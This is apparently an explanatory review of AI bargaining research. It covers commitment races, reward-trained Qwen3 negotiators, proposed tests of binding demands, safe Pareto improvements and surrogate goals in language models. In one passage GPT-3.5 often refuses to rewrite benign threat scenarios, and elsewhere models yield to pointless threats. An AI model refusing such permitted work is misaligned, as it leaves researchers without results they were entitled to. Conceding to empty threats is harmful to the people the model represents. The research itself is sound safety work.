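Common training might give agents similar starting beliefs, but those beliefs could still favour aggression. One proposal is that agents should keep the commitments they would have made before they knew who they were or what they wanted. Soto objects that an agent in that position might turn out to be very powerful and gain enormously from aggression, so an aggressive policy could still look best on average. The proposal may also have several equally natural versions, each slightly better for some agents than others. Agents could then race to commit to the version they prefer, much as companies A and B could race to commit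 to the equal or the proportional rule.

He also questions whether holding firm to a fair standard would persuade a rival to adopt it. The rival might punish any standard too far from its own. Some of the learning agents that Stastny and colleagues trained did this because they mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating. Language models would be most likely to do the same where contributions or needs are unequal, since a shared preference for equal splits doesn't settle those cases.

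Yudkowsky expects capable agents to avoid the race, because he thinks only a foolish agent would give in to a committed rival instead of using graded refusal. In reply to Soto, he adds that learning about a rival should never hurt an agent, because the agent can respond however its earlier self would have wanted. A rival could make the knowledge harmful only by punishing the agent for having it, and the rival would lose by doing that. Soto agrees that such an agent need not avoid information, but he thinks the hard part is choosing the response in advance, since agents with different starting beliefs will choose different responses and may clash.

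A commenter on the same post suggests that agents should always act on the results of their own reasoning, even if they sometimes ignore what they observe. Thinking would then never put an agent at a disadvantage, so the agent would have no reason to commit before thinking. Soto replies that this works only if other agents do the same. Some might see a benefit in exploiting agents that follow this policy, and some might commit before their beliefs had time to converge.

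Highly capable systems solve many problems that defeat people, but Soto thinks bargaining may be an exception. Improving a Go program makes it more likely to beat a person but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. More intelligent agents will get better both at coordinating and at winning a slightly larger share, and he knows of no reason to assume that coordination will improve faster.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, attempted an optimistic answer. It proposed that each side should finalise its own commitment before working out in detail what the other will do. Soon after publication, in April 2025, its author added a note expressing less certainty, and three days later another reporting a potentially fatal flaw.

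An agent committed to a fair demand can add an exception to yield if the other side has made itself unable to back down. The exception has no effect until the agent meets such a rival, and then it saves the deal. But once rivals expect agents to have this exception, they gain by making themselves unable to back down. The author still hoped the proposal could keep a small conflict between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

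Kokotajlo accepts that truly rational agents would probably handle these situations well. He is less sure that developers will build such agents, since standard theories of rational choice recommend giving in to a demand the other side has already committed to. He expects AI systems to manage at least as well as human societies do, but still counts the problem among his top priorities.

Human societies may be a poor model, however. Families pay ransoms, and governments negotiate with terrorists. An AI system that learns to bargain from human text will find plenty of examples of people giving in, as well as of people refusing unfair offers. The optimists have mostly described how a well-designed agent should respond to a commitment, but researchers have to measure whether a particular language model responds that way.

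### What training for reward does to a negotiator

In their pilot study with Qwen3, which included 8B and 14B versions, Bergemann and colleagues found that training a model to earn more made it concede more. We would expect the reverse if profit pushes companies towards tougher agents.

Imitating DeepSeek-R1 raised the models' share of the gains in completed deals by 15 to 40 percentage points, in both roles and against both test opponents, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. Reward training against GPT-4.1 then returned their shares to roughly their original levels.

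This is weak reassurance, because conceding was not always profitable. It was profitable for the 14B seller facing GPT-4.1. An agent's average earnings are its share in completed deals multiplied by the proportion of negotiations that end in a deal. This seller began with about 38 per cent of the available gains. It had at most 34 per cent after imitation, because half of its negotiations failed, and 40 per cent after reward training.

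The 8B buyer's earnings against the same opponent rose from 12 per cent to 28 per cent after imitation. Reward training, which was supposed to increase those earnings, then cut them to 14 per cent or less. A more successful training run might well have kept the tougher behaviour.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which gave an agent zero points for the bargaining result both when it walked away and when it accepted a deal at a loss, so the models had little reason to learn when to walk away. When no price could benefit both sides, the 8B seller bargaining with o3-mini accepted a losing deal 4 per cent of the time at first, 0.25 per cent after imitation and 6.5 per cent after reward training.

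That can't fully explain the 8B buyer, since the same reward gave more points for a larger share. But up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points came from correct formatting, working commands and consistent offers, which may have affected training more than the price did.

GPT-4.1 also stayed the same throughout. In a real market, rivals would train their agents too, and the best policy would depend on what they trained for. If one company trains its agent until it closes almost every deal, as the 14B seller did, another company has more reason to train its agent to hold out.

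Companies could reward their agents for something other than money. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) scores buyers on how much they saved, how far they brought the seller's price down, and how closely their purchase matched what they wanted. The researchers set the weights by asking 180 people to choose the better of two negotiations. The closeness of the match received the largest weight, though all three weights were similar. Feedback and training based on this score raised the rate of agreement for several models. A company that trains its agent to please customers might therefore get a more accommodating buyer than one that trains only for savings.

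Oh and colleagues also found that a seller's opening price could influence a model even though the seller was free to lower it. When the seller of a camera opened at 550 dollars instead of 520, three Gemini models paid 5 to 15 dollars more on average. In another negotiation, GPT-4o mini, as the buyer, lowered its offer from 480 dollars to 475 and then 450, but returned to 480 before agreeing. An agent that changes direction like this will struggle to convince anyone that its demand is fixed.

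### Facing a demand that cannot change

None of the studies above tests how a model responds when its opponent announces a binding demand. An ultimatum offer has the same payoffs, but the proposer has not committed in advance as a way to pressure the responder, so a model might treat the two differently.

The closest experiment tested how models respond to threats. For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios with help from GPT-4 and asked older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, whether to give in. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatened to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner's business unless he bought an advertisement.

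In early tests, some models seemed never to give in to threats, but even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. A pointless threat is one that would harm nobody, such as a rival's threat to spend 100 dollars on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers suspect that pretraining text contains very few truly pointless threats, so a model learns that whoever makes a threat probably has something to back it up. If so, models may learn from shared pretraining text to yield to anything worded as a threat without judging its content.

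Oesterheld and colleagues then changed the prompts to get more varied and sensible answers, so their main results don't show how often the models would give in by default. Resisting a threat of harm also differs from refusing a small share of a joint gain.

A minimal experiment on binding demands would have a model play the demand game for 100 dollars against an opponent. The tester would compare four conditions:

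- Both sides name their demands at the same time.
- The opponent announces a demand but can still change it.
- The opponent announces a demand, and the model can inspect the program that makes it binding.
- A lottery sets the opponent's binding demand.

The opponent's demand would range from 50 to 99 dollars. If the model gives way more often in the third condition than in the second, making the demand binding has an effect of its own. If the model accepts 40 dollars when a lottery set the demand but refuses 40 dollars when the opponent chose the demand, it is refusing to reward the commitment, not just objecting to an unequal split.

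The tester would repeat the conditions with several wordings and several company instructions, such as to maximise profit or to insist on fairness. The main measure would be the opponent's average earnings from each demand, compared with what it earns by asking for half. By conventional statistical standards, a tester would need about 140 trials to distinguish a model that accepts a demand for 60 three times in four from one that accepts it five times in six, and more if many of the trials share a wording.

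A second part would test whether the models race to commit. Each of two models could bind itself to a demand, but would learn of the other's choice only after a delay. The tester would record how often they commit, what they demand and how often their demands clash. The tester would also tell some models that the opponent usually yields, and others that it usually refuses unfair demands. If the first group commits more often or demands more, a reputation for yielding invites higher demands.

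The delay can cause a clash even between agents that would have backed down. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If verification takes time, both may commit before either can see what the other has done. Each could promise to drop its demand if the other had made an incompatible one, but a rival that knew about the promise could exploit it by demanding more.

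### Reducing the damage without agreeing on what is fair

Agents that cannot agree on a fair split may still reduce the harm their disagreements cause. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the idea in a 2022 paper.

Suppose A's agent demands 60 dollars out of 100 and B's demands 50. If the talks fail, the companies go to court, which costs each of them 30 dollars, and neither gets any of the 100. Both companies could instruct their agents to bargain exactly as before, but to offer to drop the lawsuit if the talks fail and the other agent has the same instruction. Each company then ends up with nothing instead of losing 30 dollars.

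The companies do not need to agree on whether the equal or the proportional rule is fair, because neither agent changes its demand. The instruction would work just as well if A's agent demanded 90, and would change nothing if the two demands were compatible. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls an agent with such an instruction a renegotiation program.

More ambitious versions also recover some of the money. In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues described conditions under which each agent would want to use an arrangement that leaves it no worse off than if it had accepted the other's demand in full. In this example, A would get at least 50 dollars and B at least 40. But the result depends on assumptions about what the agents believe and can verify. It may also be harder to get agents to take part if one of them moves first, so an open, early commitment could undermine this remedy too.

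Reducing the cost of a failed negotiation can also tempt agents to demand more. Suppose A isn't sure whether B will insist on 50 dollars or settle for 40. If a clash leads to court, demanding 60 is better for A than demanding 50 only if the chance that B insists is below one in nine. If B agrees to drop the lawsuit, a clash costs nothing and the limit rises to one in six, so B would face a demand for 60 more often. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to take part only if doing so gives the other side no reason to raise its demand, but how they would check this is an open question.

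Agents may also disagree about which improvement to use. Once A and B have agreed to drop the lawsuit, they could still argue about how to divide any money they recover. A shared fairness prior might help then, because less is at stake and any obvious split would be better than a second failure.

### Surrogate goals in language models

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement for dealing with threats. A company makes its agent care about something harmless as much as the agent cares about a real harm, so that other agents can threaten the harmless thing instead. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, Alice wants Bob's business to leave a local market, and she could threaten to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking it. Bob tells his agent to treat a threat by Alice to burn 100 dollars of her own money exactly as it would treat the advertising threat.

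Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob 500 dollars and his agent gives in to 40 per cent of threats. Bob's expected loss from threats that Alice carries out is 300 dollars if she threatens to run the advertisements, and zero if she threatens to burn money. His agent gives in just as often in both cases, and carrying out either threat costs Alice 100 dollars, so she has no reason to object. The two sides do not need to agree on whether Bob should leave the market.

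The difficulty is getting a language model to respond equally to both threats. The researchers tried four methods:

1. **A single prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
2. **Fine-tuning**, which is further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer threats to burn money as it would answer ordinary threats.
3. **A three-step procedure** asked the model whether a message contained a threat to burn money, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked it to respond to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation.
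4. **A refined three-step procedure** also used fine-tuning to improve the rewriting.

In the three-step procedure, the model never sees the original threat when it decides whether to give in. If the first two steps work perfectly, it has to respond as it would to an ordinary threat. A model that knew the threat was only to burn money might be less willing to give in, since nobody it represents would suffer.

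The researchers tested each method by comparing how often a model gave in to a threat to burn money with how often it had originally given in to the matching ordinary threat. Fine-tuning brought the two rates closest together, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so the three-step procedure gave usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

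A surrogate goal should not affect what an agent does when nobody is threatening it. Bob would not want his agent to spend his money to stop strangers from burning theirs. In 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat, the three-step procedure changed the models' choices by between 1 and 5 percentage points on average. The single prompt changed them by slightly more than 5 points when the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when it did not. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The researchers favour the three-step procedure because it combined accurate responses to threats with the fewest side effects.

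These tests measured only how the threatened agent responds. No second agent chose which threat to make, so it is unclear whether real opponents would switch to the harmless threat of burning money. They would have to believe that this threat works just as well, and even then they would have no reason to prefer it. Bob could give them a reason by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats. The models also had only two choices, to give in or not. An agent that could respond with its own advertising campaign would need an equivalent response to a threat to burn money, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

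Surrogate goals also leave an agent just as easy to pressure as before. If company B's agent yields to every threat, it will also yield to every threat to burn money, so A still gains by threatening it. In the plain 100-dollar game, a failed deal leaves both sides with nothing but does no further harm, so there is no threatened damage for a surrogate goal to deflect.
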